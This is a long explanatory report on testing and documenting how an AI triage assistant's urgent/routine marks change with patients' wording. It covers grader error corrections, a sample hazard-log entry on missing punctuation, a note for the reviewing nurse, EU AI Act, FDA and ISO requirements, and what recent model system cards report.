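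### Graders that accept too much

A lenient grader can hide brittleness. Suppose an assistant's advice is right for 90% of formally worded messages and 70% of slangy ones. A grader that accepts all the right advice and half of the wrong advice will mark 95% and 85% of the responses as correct, which halves the gap.

Leniency is common among judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compared judges with expert markers of students' mathematics, describes cases where the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too high a score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges does not help if they make the same mistake.

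Other judges are too strict. In a test of legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that the judge rejected an answer people had accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one they had rejected in only 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were correct but not specific enough. Giving a judge the correct answer can also make it too strict. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that judges given a model solution sometimes rejected valid answers, possibly because they treated the solution as a strict template, which is the kind of rigid matching that judges are supposed to replace.

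### Sensitivity that misread answers can't explain

A tester can often grade an agent on what it did rather than on the wording of its answer. In the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, a program compares the final state of the booking database with the correct state. Rewording the instructions still affected the agents' success, so rigid answer matching cannot fully explain the variation.

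*ToolRobustBench* (2026) suggests the same thing, but its results are harder to interpret. Seven models that call software tools succeeded in 97.9% of unaltered tasks and 77.3% of tasks in which the user's request had been changed. Some of the changes may have altered what the user wanted, in which case a different action could have been correct.

Besides the false collapse on science questions, Karmakar and Chatterjee found evidence of real brittleness. Moving the instruction away from the sentence to classify lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of five models and two benchmarks, by 6 to 47 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the models could no longer tell whether to classify the sentence or continue it, but they did not test this.

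The two sides of the dispute mostly measure different things. Hua and colleagues varied the template around fixed benchmark questions and looked mainly at average accuracy. Their results are a good reason to distrust large swings in older benchmark scores, especially those based on log-likelihood or exact matching. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the users' own words vary. As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, users paraphrase, add irrelevant context and correct themselves halfway through a task. For testing before deployment, the most relevant evidence is still the experiment on reworded clinical messages, where the models gave yes-or-no answers that needed little interpretation.

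### How to check the grader

The simplest precaution is to give the grader as little to interpret as possible. If the assistant must end its advice with "urgent" or "routine", a program can compare those labels directly. *PSF-Med* (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about medical images and counted a flip whenever paraphrasing the question changed the answer. But it excluded unclear replies such as "cannot determine", which the practice's tester would count as a third output.

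If a test can't avoid using a judge, the tester should save every output in full. Karmakar and Chatterjee could correct their scores without rerunning the models only because they had saved the text. The judge's verdicts also need a fixed format. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, but almost none were after the software enforced a format.

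The next step is to grade a sample by hand. At the practice, two clinicians could each read 100 pairs of sentences that the grader recorded as different and 100 that it recorded as the same, without seeing its verdicts. Only the second group can reveal changes that a lenient grader missed. Clinicians make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in hand-graded labels carry over into the estimate of a grader's reliability. A third clinician should therefore grade any pairs on which the first two disagree.

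The tester then sends the same saved outputs to the grader twice, at different times. Ayyagari did this ten times with four judges at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts in about 5% of pairs of runs. The rate ranged from 0.13% to almost 10% across the four judges, so the tester has to measure it for the particular judge being used. The test should also use the software that will run the judge in practice, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one model's results matched across repeated runs much less often inside an agent program than through a direct connection.

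Finally, the tester rewords the grader's instruction and checks whether this changes the verdicts more than repeating an identical run does. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, two runs of the original instruction for finding small flaws overlapped by 0.683, and runs with the original and a paraphrase overlapped by 0.751, so rewording added no visible instability. If rewording does add instability, the tester can use several wordings, take the majority verdict and report how often the verdicts split.

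Repeating the grading cannot replace checking the grades by hand. The grading program that lowered the measured accuracy to 14% in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study would have given the same wrong scores every time, so its flip rate was zero.

### What a 5% grader flip rate does to a measured 13%

Suppose the grader gives different readings of the same sentence 5% of the time, and the test of the sentence-writing assistant shows a flip rate of 13%. Let g be the grader's flip rate, d the real share of pairs in which the assistant's advice changed, and m the measured share. If the grader's errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, it records a false change in a share g of the unchanged pairs and misses a share g of the real changes. Then

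m = g(1 − d) + d(1 − g) = g + d(1 − 2g)

Solving for d gives

d = (m − g) / (1 − 2g) = (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.90 ≈ 0.089

So only about 8.9% of the pairs really changed, and almost a third of the measured rate came from the grader. The same correction applies to repeats of the same wording. If those repeats differed 7% of the time, the results would be as follows.

| | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
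| Different wordings | 13% | 8.9% |
| Same wording | 7% | 2.2% |
| Excess due to wording | 6 points | 6.7 points |

Subtracting the rate for repeats already removes the grader's false changes, since they affect both rates. The difference slightly underestimates the assistant's brittleness because the grader also misses some real changes, but reporting only the 13% would exaggerate it.

This doesn't work if the grader's errors depend on the patient's wording. For instance, slangy messages might lead the assistant to write vaguer advice, which the grader misreads more often. The hand-graded pairs give an estimate that doesn't assume the errors are unrelated to wording. If 65 of the 100 pairs recorded as different really differ, and so does 1 of the 100 recorded as the same, the real rate is 0.13 × 0.65 + 0.87 × 0.01, or about 9.3%. The one missed change adds almost one percentage point because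 that group is much larger, so it may be worth reading more of the pairs recorded as the same.

Accuracy needs its own correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating from a hand-graded sample how often the judge accepts right answers, q₁, and how often it rejects wrong ones, q₀. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, the true accuracy is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

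*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. For the lenient grader above, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0.5, so the formula corrects its 85% for slangy messages to (0.85 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.5, or 70%, which is the true accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then small. If the hand-graded sample contained only 20 wrong answers and the grader rejected 10 of them, the true q₀ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. The corrected accuracy would then range from about 44% to 79%, and the practice would do better to find a stricter grader than to rely on the formula.

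## Writing the record of erratic behaviour

The nurse cannot tell from a flip rate of 13% which messages to reread. The tester has to find out what the messages with changed marks have in common and write it down for the nurse, the practice and the next tester. The behaviour record contains one entry for each such finding.

### From a flip rate to a trigger

Hasty phone typing changed more marks than any other rewording in the practice's test. On 16 of the 200 messages, it was the only wording that the assistant always got wrong. A hasty version differs from its original in spelling, capitals, abbreviations and punctuation, so the tester takes the 16 hasty versions and undoes one kind of change at a time. Suppose correcting the spelling restores the right mark on two messages, and putting back the full stops and commas restores it on 11. Missing punctuation is then the likely trigger, where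 a trigger is a feature of the input that makes the failure more likely.

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for triggers in a similar way, by comparing robot instructions that differed in a single edit. One of their models, π0.5, controls a simulated robot from camera images and a written instruction. It turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate".

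Anyone who tries enough edits will also find some false triggers by chance. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of instructions for π0.5 and expected about 21 to differ significantly by chance. On tasks from the model's final round of training, 44% of pairs differed significantly, far more than chance can explain. On other tasks only 5% did, which could all be chance. The practice's tester should therefore check whether the effect of punctuation also appears in new messages.

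### A complete entry

This is the entry after such a confirmation, with 150 new messages.

| Field | Entry 7: missing punctuation |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Assistant 2.3, model version of 12 October 2026, instruction 14, default temperature |
| Operating conditions | Messages in English, typed into the practice's web form by patients or their relatives, mostly on phones |
| Change made | Removed all full stops, commas and question marks, and nothing else. Two clinicians confirmed that each message kept its meaning. |
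| Expected relation | Stay urgent |
| Cases | 150 messages, all urgent in the clinicians' judgement. Five runs of each version, with the majority mark counted. |
| Result | 27 messages fell from urgent to routine (18%, 95% interval 12% to 24%) and 4 rose from routine to urgent. When the tester repeated the five runs with the punctuation left in, 3 fell. |
| Example pair | "Since lunch I've had pain across my chest, my left arm feels heavy and I feel sick." Urgent in 5 of 5 runs. |
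| | "Since lunch I've had pain across my chest my left arm feels heavy and I feel sick" Routine in 5 of 5 runs. |
| Seriousness | A delay of several hours in an emergency, which one patient might not survive. Consequence major, likelihood low, risk rating 3 out of 5. |
| Visible sign | No full stops, commas or question marks anywhere in the message |
| What to do | The nurse opens the message whatever its mark, which adds about 35 messages a day. |
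| Not tested | Messages with only some punctuation missing, messages under ten words, dictated messages |
| Lapses | When anyone changes the model, the instruction or the web form, and on 1 June 2027 at the latest |

The record has to give the number of cases as well as the number of failures, because 27 failures would be a disaster in 30 messages but a minor fault in 3,000. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 times that test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode. The four manufacturers rank in a different order by events per mile than by total events.

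The example pair lets readers judge whether the change in wording was fair. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair in which the first question asks for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and the second asks for the "geographical location". A small Llama model answered the first correctly but replied "Sudan's confluence" to the second. The paper counts this as a failure caused by wording. A reader who sees both questions will notice that the second no longer asks for a city, so the reply is vague but hardly wrong.

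The practice can rate the seriousness of an error on a scale from the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which lists the hazards of a British standard for exchanging health records. The log grades consequences from minor to catastrophic and likelihood from very low to very high, and a grid turns each combination into a rating from 1 to 5. The death of one patient counts as major. The tester has to estimate the likelihood of that harm, not of the flip, since many patients whose message waits until the afternoon come to no harm. A major harm of low likelihood is rated 3, a risk that the practice may accept only if reducing it further is impractical. Medium likelihood gives the same rating, so the tester doesn't have to decide between the two.

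Pan and colleagues suggest a simpler measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. But they point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and an average can hide those few. It is therefore safer to record the worst plausible outcome in the entry.

The field for what the tester did not test is easy to leave out. Without it, a reader who finds no mention of dictated messages can't tell whether they caused no problems or nobody tested them.

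Each entry also needs a point at which it expires. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier for toxic comments whose first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Its developers had largely corrected this by version 5, so a warning based on version 1 would have been outdated. A change in how patients write can also make an entry obsolete. If the practice allows dictation and the speech software leaves out all punctuation, the nurse would have to open nearly every dictated message under her rule.

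### The note for the nurse

The nurse doesn't need the temperature or the interval. Her note is two sentences long:

"Open every message that has no full stops, commas or question marks, even if the assistant has marked it routine. When we took the punctuation out of urgent messages, nearly one in five dropped to routine."

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such notes behaviour descriptions. One example is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They recommend that a description be actionable, so that people know when and how to override the system; simple enough to remember; and significant, meaning that it covers a common or dangerous fault. They took these principles from earlier research. Their own experiments compared people who saw descriptions with people who saw none, so they did not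 test whether following the principles makes a description work better.

The note and the entry have to differ because their readers use them differently. The nurse has a few seconds per message and needs to know which ones to open, and in the full entry she would have to find that instruction among a dozen fields. The entry has to let a second tester repeat the experiment and let the practice's managers weigh the 18% figure against the work of opening 35 more messages a day. From the note alone, the managers could not see that the true figure might be 12% or 24%, or that nobody had tested dictated messages.

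The short version still has to agree with the long one. 119 of the 150 messages kept their mark, so it would be false to write "The assistant can't read messages without punctuation", even though that is easier to remember. The note should also include the entry's number, so that whoever closes entry 7 knows which note to remove from the nurse's screen.

### When nobody can find a trigger

Missing punctuation explains only a small part of this assistant's brittleness. Its mark depended on the wording for 54 of the 200 messages, and restoring the punctuation corrected 11 of them. Those 11 account for about 2 of the 9 percentage points by which the flip rate exceeded chance. Suppose the tester then compares the wordings of the other 43 messages by length, hesitant phrases and the position of the main complaint, and finds nothing that distinguishes those that fail from those that work.

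Erratic behaviour may have a trigger that nobody has thought of. In Watts and Cui's tests, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". This trigger is simple to write down, but few people would have guessed it, because the more ordinary phrase is the one that usually failed.

In other cases, it may be impossible to describe a trigger in a way that people can use. Calling an aubergine purple raised the success rate of another robot model, π0, by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Watts and Cui point out that no fixed rule about mentioning the colour can suit both tasks. A warning about "purple" would therefore mislead people on one of them. Replacing "plate" with "dish" reduced success by 19 points for π0 and 56 for π0.5, so a warning about "dish" would be worth writing.

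It would help if the system could flag its own doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues treat the ability to predict likely failures as a separate part of reliability, which they call predictability. Razavi and colleagues tested something similar by asking two small models from 2024 whether they could answer 11,469 trivia questions, each in its original form and nine rewordings. On one of the two question sets, the Llama model predicted success almost every time, although fewer than half of the versions got a correct answer. Other programs that the researchers trained to predict success were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half for guessing. A model can also fail because a question is hard, so these results only partly concern wording, and newer models may predict their own failures better. The practice would have to test its own assistant before relying on its stated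 confidence.

If the tester finds no trigger, they can record only a rate and a rule for checking. The entry would give the flip rate of 13%, compared with 4% for identical repeats, and list the features tried without success so that the next tester doesn't test them again. The tester would write "none known" in the "visible sign" field.

The rule could be for the software to send each message a second time, reworded in one of the five ways from the test, and flag it for the nurse if the two marks differ. This would catch more errors than having the nurse read messages at random. With 300 messages a day, the software would flag about 39. Based on the assistant's expected results from the test, these would include about 22 of the day's 60 wrong marks. If the nurse read 39 messages at random, she would find about 8.

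The flags usually catch a mark that is wrong in only one wording, because the two marks then differ. As in the test, they miss errors that both wordings share, and here no clinician has checked that the rewordings keep their meaning. A safer rule for chest pain is for the nurse to open every message that mentions it.

### Forms the record can take

Several existing kinds of document can hold part of this record. The best known is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed as a one- or two-page summary in nine sections. The "factors" section covers conditions that affect performance, including the surroundings and the instrument that captured the input, so typing on a phone would belong there. The card also has places for known bugs by version, how much the measurements vary, and groups that the testers left out. One suggested warning, that a model is "not for use on text examples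 shorter than 100 tokens", describes a trigger in a single line.

A model card describes a model, but the practice's fault may come from its own instruction or web form. Two pages also leave too little room for a table like entry 7 for every fault. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, which is a good reason to include example pairs that others can run.

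Datasheets, which have been described as a companion to model cards, document a dataset. The practice could write one for its test messages, covering who produced the rewordings, what instructions the clinicians received and how often the clinicians agreed. Evidence about the quality of the test belongs in the datasheet, but a datasheet has no section for how the assistant behaved.

System cards cover the whole product, including the model, its instruction and any filters. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes the version closest to a behaviour record. This card contains a log of hazards, the probability of each given a certain input, the safeguards against it and a history of changes. In the paper's invented example, a health chatbot gives dangerous medical advice when users frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developers number the hazard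 ASH-2025-0142, adjust a filter and the chatbot's instruction, and publish version 1.3 of the card with the change listed.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want the card to be machine-readable, so that software can block a release if a known hazard has no stated mitigation. The practice could likewise have software switch off the assistant's "routine" mark when an important entry lapses. Their proposal provides less for the human partner, because the log describes the technical and policy safeguards against a hazard but includes no equivalent of a sign that the nurse can see.

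Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, build failure-mode tables for human-AI teams by listing every point at which a person and a system exchange information and asking how each exchange could fail. They treat run-to-run variation and sensitivity to small input changes as separate questions. In their fictional example, an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. One entry is that the recommended order changes frequently. Another is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, which they trace partly to an order that shifts after small changes in the data. The controller may then begin to ignore the system, or may follow it without understanding it.

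The main advantage of such a table is that an engineer can draw it up before the system exists, but for the same reason it contains no measured rates. Pan and colleagues' general table of AI failures has the same limitation. Its row for brittleness lists typical causes, such as reliance on surface cues, and remedies, such as a fixed input format and a safe fallback. A practice can use it for ideas about what to test and how to handle a fault, but the rates have to be measured on the practice's own system.

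The practice should probably keep its entries in a hazard log that it updates itself, and use a failure-mode table to work out what each fault means for the nurse. The supplier's model card can't replace this log, because the supplier has not seen the practice's instruction or its patients' messages. England already has separate clinical-safety standards for makers and users of health software, but they do not adequately address newer technologies such as AI, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

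### Objections to documenting faults

A working fix for the fault in entry 7 would be better than a note describing it, but the nurse would need the note until the fix had been tested. The practice could, for example, have software add punctuation before the assistant reads a message. That fix would need its own test because a patient who types "no chest pain" may be denying chest pain, or may be answering "no" to an earlier question and then reporting chest pain, and added punctuation could turn one meaning into the other.

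Deployers often can't retrain the model, and retraining may not be enough. The developers of Watts and Cui's π0 model had already trained it on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive, which helped, but single edits still changed its success rate by up to 61 points. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described fixing one problem and then seeing the model start to fail in unrelated ways.

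A written description can also lead to a fix. Watts and Cui gave a language model thousands of scored instructions and had it derive 10 to 20 plain rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each new instruction before the robot model received it. On 12 tasks that were not used to derive the rules, the success rate for instructions in unfamiliar wording rose by a relative 16% to 27%, without retraining. The tests used simulated robots and short commands, and patients' messages would be harder to rewrite safely.

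Few people read long lists, and Cabrera and colleagues base their advice on research showing that people start to ignore alerts that appear all the time. This is a reason to keep the notes few, and the nurse sees one only when a message without punctuation is on her screen. The technical file can be as long as necessary because a tester only has to look up the entries that a new model version affects.

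*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) offers two measures for choosing which faults to record. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall within the described group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. The assistant marks about 40 of the practice's 200 original messages wrongly. Suppose that 30 of the 200 have no punctuation and it marks 12 of these wrongly. The coverage is then 12/40, or 30%, and the error ratio is 12/18, or 0.67. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum ratio of 0.5, which is one error in three attempts, but they accept that a lower one may be right in medicine. "Complicated messages" might have higher coverage, but the group would include so many correctly marked messages that the warning would be of little use.

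A short list will leave out most errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required. Only one skill met their minimum for GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors, while five did for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6%. Another way of sorting the problems might have captured more, but finding good groups is hard. GPT-4o came close to recovering the known groups when the researchers gave it all of a model's wrong answers and asked what they had in common, but an earlier method that clustered similar problems did not. The nurse's notes should therefore never suggest that messages not on the list are safe.

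Publishing a system's weak points could also help people who want to exploit them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics raised the same objection to open-source software, but openness led people to find and repair flaws faster. They recommend publishing the design, the test methods and a general description of each hazard, but sharing exact exploits and filter thresholds only through trusted channels.

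The comparison with software is only partly convincing, because a programmer can often repair a known flaw within days, while a model's sensitivity to wording may last until the next version or longer. But the recommended division still makes sense for the practice. Learning that missing punctuation can make an urgent message look routine doesn't help anyone jump the queue, and it may help honest patients write more clearly. Queue-jumpers could, however, use a list of phrases that get a request for tablets marked as urgent. They couldn't discover those phrases by trial and error, because patients never see their marks, so the practice should keep the list in the technical file.

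## What the law requires and what developers publish

The practice wrote its entry on missing punctuation voluntarily. If the practice were in Ireland, EU law would eventually require the assistant's maker to provide some of the same information. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include products such as medical devices, or safety components of them, for which EU product law already requires an outside check. They also include systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. Sorting a practice's daily messages may not count as emergency triage, but software that helps decide how soon a patient gets care would probably be a medical device anyway.

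### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both respects throughout the system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. A patient who leaves out every full stop arguably introduces such an inconsistency, but the article doesn't mention testing small input changes or set a maximum flip rate. It is more specific about attacks, listing poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

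Article 9 requires the maker to test the system before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. The maker chooses the metrics, and that choice can decide the result. When tested on hasty typing, the practice's assistant had a perfect prompt-robustness ratio of 1, although 40 of 200 marks changed. A maker who declared only that ratio would be reporting an accurate figure but hiding the changed marks.

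The technical documentation described in Annex IV makes this easier to challenge. It must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and dated and signed test reports. The maker also has to explain why its metrics suit the system, so an assessor could ask why the ratio was a sensible choice for triage. Still, a maker could satisfy the wording of Annex IV without testing the system on reworded messages.

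The duty to disclose faults is clearer than the duty to look for them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the maker tested and that the deployer can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect them. A maker who knew that the system marked 18% of urgent messages as routine when their punctuation was removed would have to tell the practice. If the maker had never tested punctuation, the case would depend on the word "foreseeable". It is easy to foresee that patients will type carelessly, but much less obvious that this will change how the system marks their messages.

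Article 14 requires the maker to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it, such as the nurse, can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article prescribes no format, so either the nurse's two-sentence note or a long manual could serve as part of this, even if she never opens the manual.

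Under Article 26, the practice would itself have to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose is legally treated as its maker and takes on the maker's obligations. A practice that wrote its own triage instruction for an ordinary chatbot might therefore have to produce the Annex IV file itself.

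### When these duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and the other products covered by Annex I. If the assistant fell into both groups, its maker would, on a cautious reading, have to be ready by the earlier date. Other parts of the Act already apply, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

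According to the regulation, the delay is partly due to the late arrival of technical standards. A maker that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, so if such a standard for robustness required a test with reworded inputs, most makers would run one. Without such a standard, each maker has to work out what an "appropriate" level of robustness means.

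A maker that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The regulation's explanation of this rule doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model is a significant change. It would be odd if it weren't, since entry 7 lapses when that model is replaced.

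The rules for medical devices may also become lighter. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit particular duties, including those in Articles 13 to 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties, so makers of medical software can't yet know exactly which documents they will need. For AI in machinery, the EU is moving equivalent requirements into its machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

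Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending text, notes that the changes simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones. A start-up selling the assistant might therefore produce a shorter technical file than Annex IV suggests, which could make a fault like the one in entry 7 harder for an assessor to find.

Makers and deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with their systems, such as the nurse, taking into account the staff's training and the people affected. Under the original wording, these measures had to aim for a "sufficient" level of literacy, but the amended article states that no one has to guarantee a particular level. The practice could meet this duty partly by showing the nurse a few pairs of messages that got different marks.

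The amended Act also refers once to repeatable behaviour, in its ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. For systems not intended for this, the ban depends on whether such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whether the maker has adequate safeguards. A maker would need repeated runs to test reproducibility, but the explanation of the ban doesn't specify a number of runs or a threshold.

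The AI Act does not govern a practice's purely local system in England. However, the clinical-safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require makers and users of health software there to keep a hazard log. An English practice could therefore record entry 7 in the log it already has to keep.

### Guidance and technical standards

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. It recommends that makers report performance for relevant patient groups and tell users about known limitations, and it includes an example model card. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, but the law requires many devices to get the agency's clearance or approval before sale. A maker that does not follow the guidance therefore has to show by other means that its device is safe and effective.

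Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a device maker can describe future changes to its AI in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. If the plan included a rewording test, the maker would repeat it for every update, which would help catch faults that appear or disappear when the model changes.

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, and to document how far the results carry over to other conditions. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, it advises against judging a system from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. The practice's test follows this advice more closely than a general benchmark score would, because it uses old messages from the practice's own patients.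 NIST published a draft in January 2026 on how to choose automated benchmarks for language models, run them and report the results.

The standard that deals most directly with small input changes is ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays the same for every input within a stated range. One of the properties it describes is called stability. For an input x, a classifier f and a largest permitted change ε, it amounts to

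f(x′) = f(x) whenever no number in x′ differs from its counterpart in x by more than ε

The example of narrow margins shows how such a proof works. The margin between "urgent" and "routine" rose by 0.3 for each unit increase in one number and fell by 0.4 for each unit increase in the other. Suppose these two numbers were the input itself and the formula held exactly. If each could move by up to ε, the margin could fall by at most 0.7ε. The close call, with a margin of 0.20, would be stable for any ε below about 0.29, and the clear case, with a margin of 2.94, for any ε below 4.2. A real network has many layers, so the software has to track the ranges of possible values through each one.

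This is stronger evidence than any number of sampled tests, because it covers every input in the range. It suits temperatures, blood pressures and slight changes in image brightness. Patients' sentences have no comparable scale, since the paracetamol overdose differs from the ordinary dose by a single character. For text, the practice has to keep sampling rewordings and having clinicians check them. ISO has also worked on a third part about statistical methods, which are closer to what the practice does.

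| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Appropriate robustness, tests against the maker's own metrics, disclosure of known limits |
| AI Act, products under Annex I | Yes, from 2 August 2028, with possible limits | The same |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | No | Performance by patient group, known limitations, planned changes |
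| NIST's framework and profile | No | Evidence from conditions like those of use |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Methods for proving stability within a stated range |

### What the newest system cards cover

Developers of general-purpose models publish long safety documents well before the high-risk duties begin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a chapter called "Robustness" with two parts, one on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) and one on prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduces GPT-6.1 Terra, cover the same two topics under that heading. A practice manager who wanted to know how a model handles patients' spelling would find only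 tests of deliberate attack in these chapters.

In the Astra card's chapters on safety, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, no heading mentions rewording, repeated runs or input noise. Some tests come close. One gives the model a broken search tool, but it is grouped with tests for deceiving users, so it presumably checks whether the model admits the failure, not whether it still completes the task. Another tests mental health conversations with simulated users, but those users are adversarial. A third simulates deployment with traffic from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. That is fairly close to testing under operating conditions, but the aim is to forecast misaligned behaviour.

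Developers often mention repeated runs only in a note on method, so a report's headings are weak evidence of whether a test was repeated. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, averaged over 10 trials. Averaging makes the score more precise but doesn't show whether the model solved the same tasks every time. Publishing the average alongside pass^10, the share of tasks solved in all 10 trials, would show this without further runs.

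OpenAI expanded the Astra card's account of its limitations six days after publication. In the change log, OpenAI now cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The caution concerns alignment tests, but it applies equally to tests of prompt wording. Deployers should treat a clean result in a card as evidence only about the settings tested.

The newest cards date from November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and much of it concerns biological, chemical and cyber risks and AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the card and includes a section on "jailbreak robustness", so "robustness" again refers to attacks. He writes that he concentrates on what is new and important and skips results that look as expected, so the card could include a routine paraphrase test that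 doesn't appear in his headings.

Anthropic's system cards cover similar topics. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for its newest models has chapters on cyber risks, safeguards and harmlessness, and agent safety, which includes prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology. A medical message could conceivably trigger a safeguard in one configuration and not in the other, so a behaviour record should name the configuration as well as the model.

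The version number matters just as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the models on 9 November, 69 days after the card for 5.1. If releases continued at that interval, a deployer that adopted each one would have to repeat its rewording test about five times a year.

Google's model cards have tended to be shorter. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, now a generation old, listed hallucinations and occasional slowness or timeouts as known limitations. That would not help a nurse decide which messages to reread. But Google DeepMind has since published one of the most informative tests of repeats and variants, the exam by Kelly and colleagues, which included competitors' models. So a deployer may find the figures it needs in a research paper even when a model's card doesn't contain them.

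### Audits of documentation

Large audits show that weak documentation of limits is common. In 2024, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. Fewer than half of the models had a card, though those that did accounted for about nine in ten downloads. Most cards had some content in the training section, but fewer than one in five had any in the limitations section, and the share was similarly low for evaluation. These figures are old and, because many of the models came from hobbyists and students, a poor guide to the large laboratories.

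The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In its 2025 edition, the average fell from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised their indicators since the previous edition, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less. The index also covers many subjects unrelated to brittleness, such as training data and computing power, so a deployer would still have to check whether a high-scoring company had tested its models on reworded prompts.

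### Who could test what

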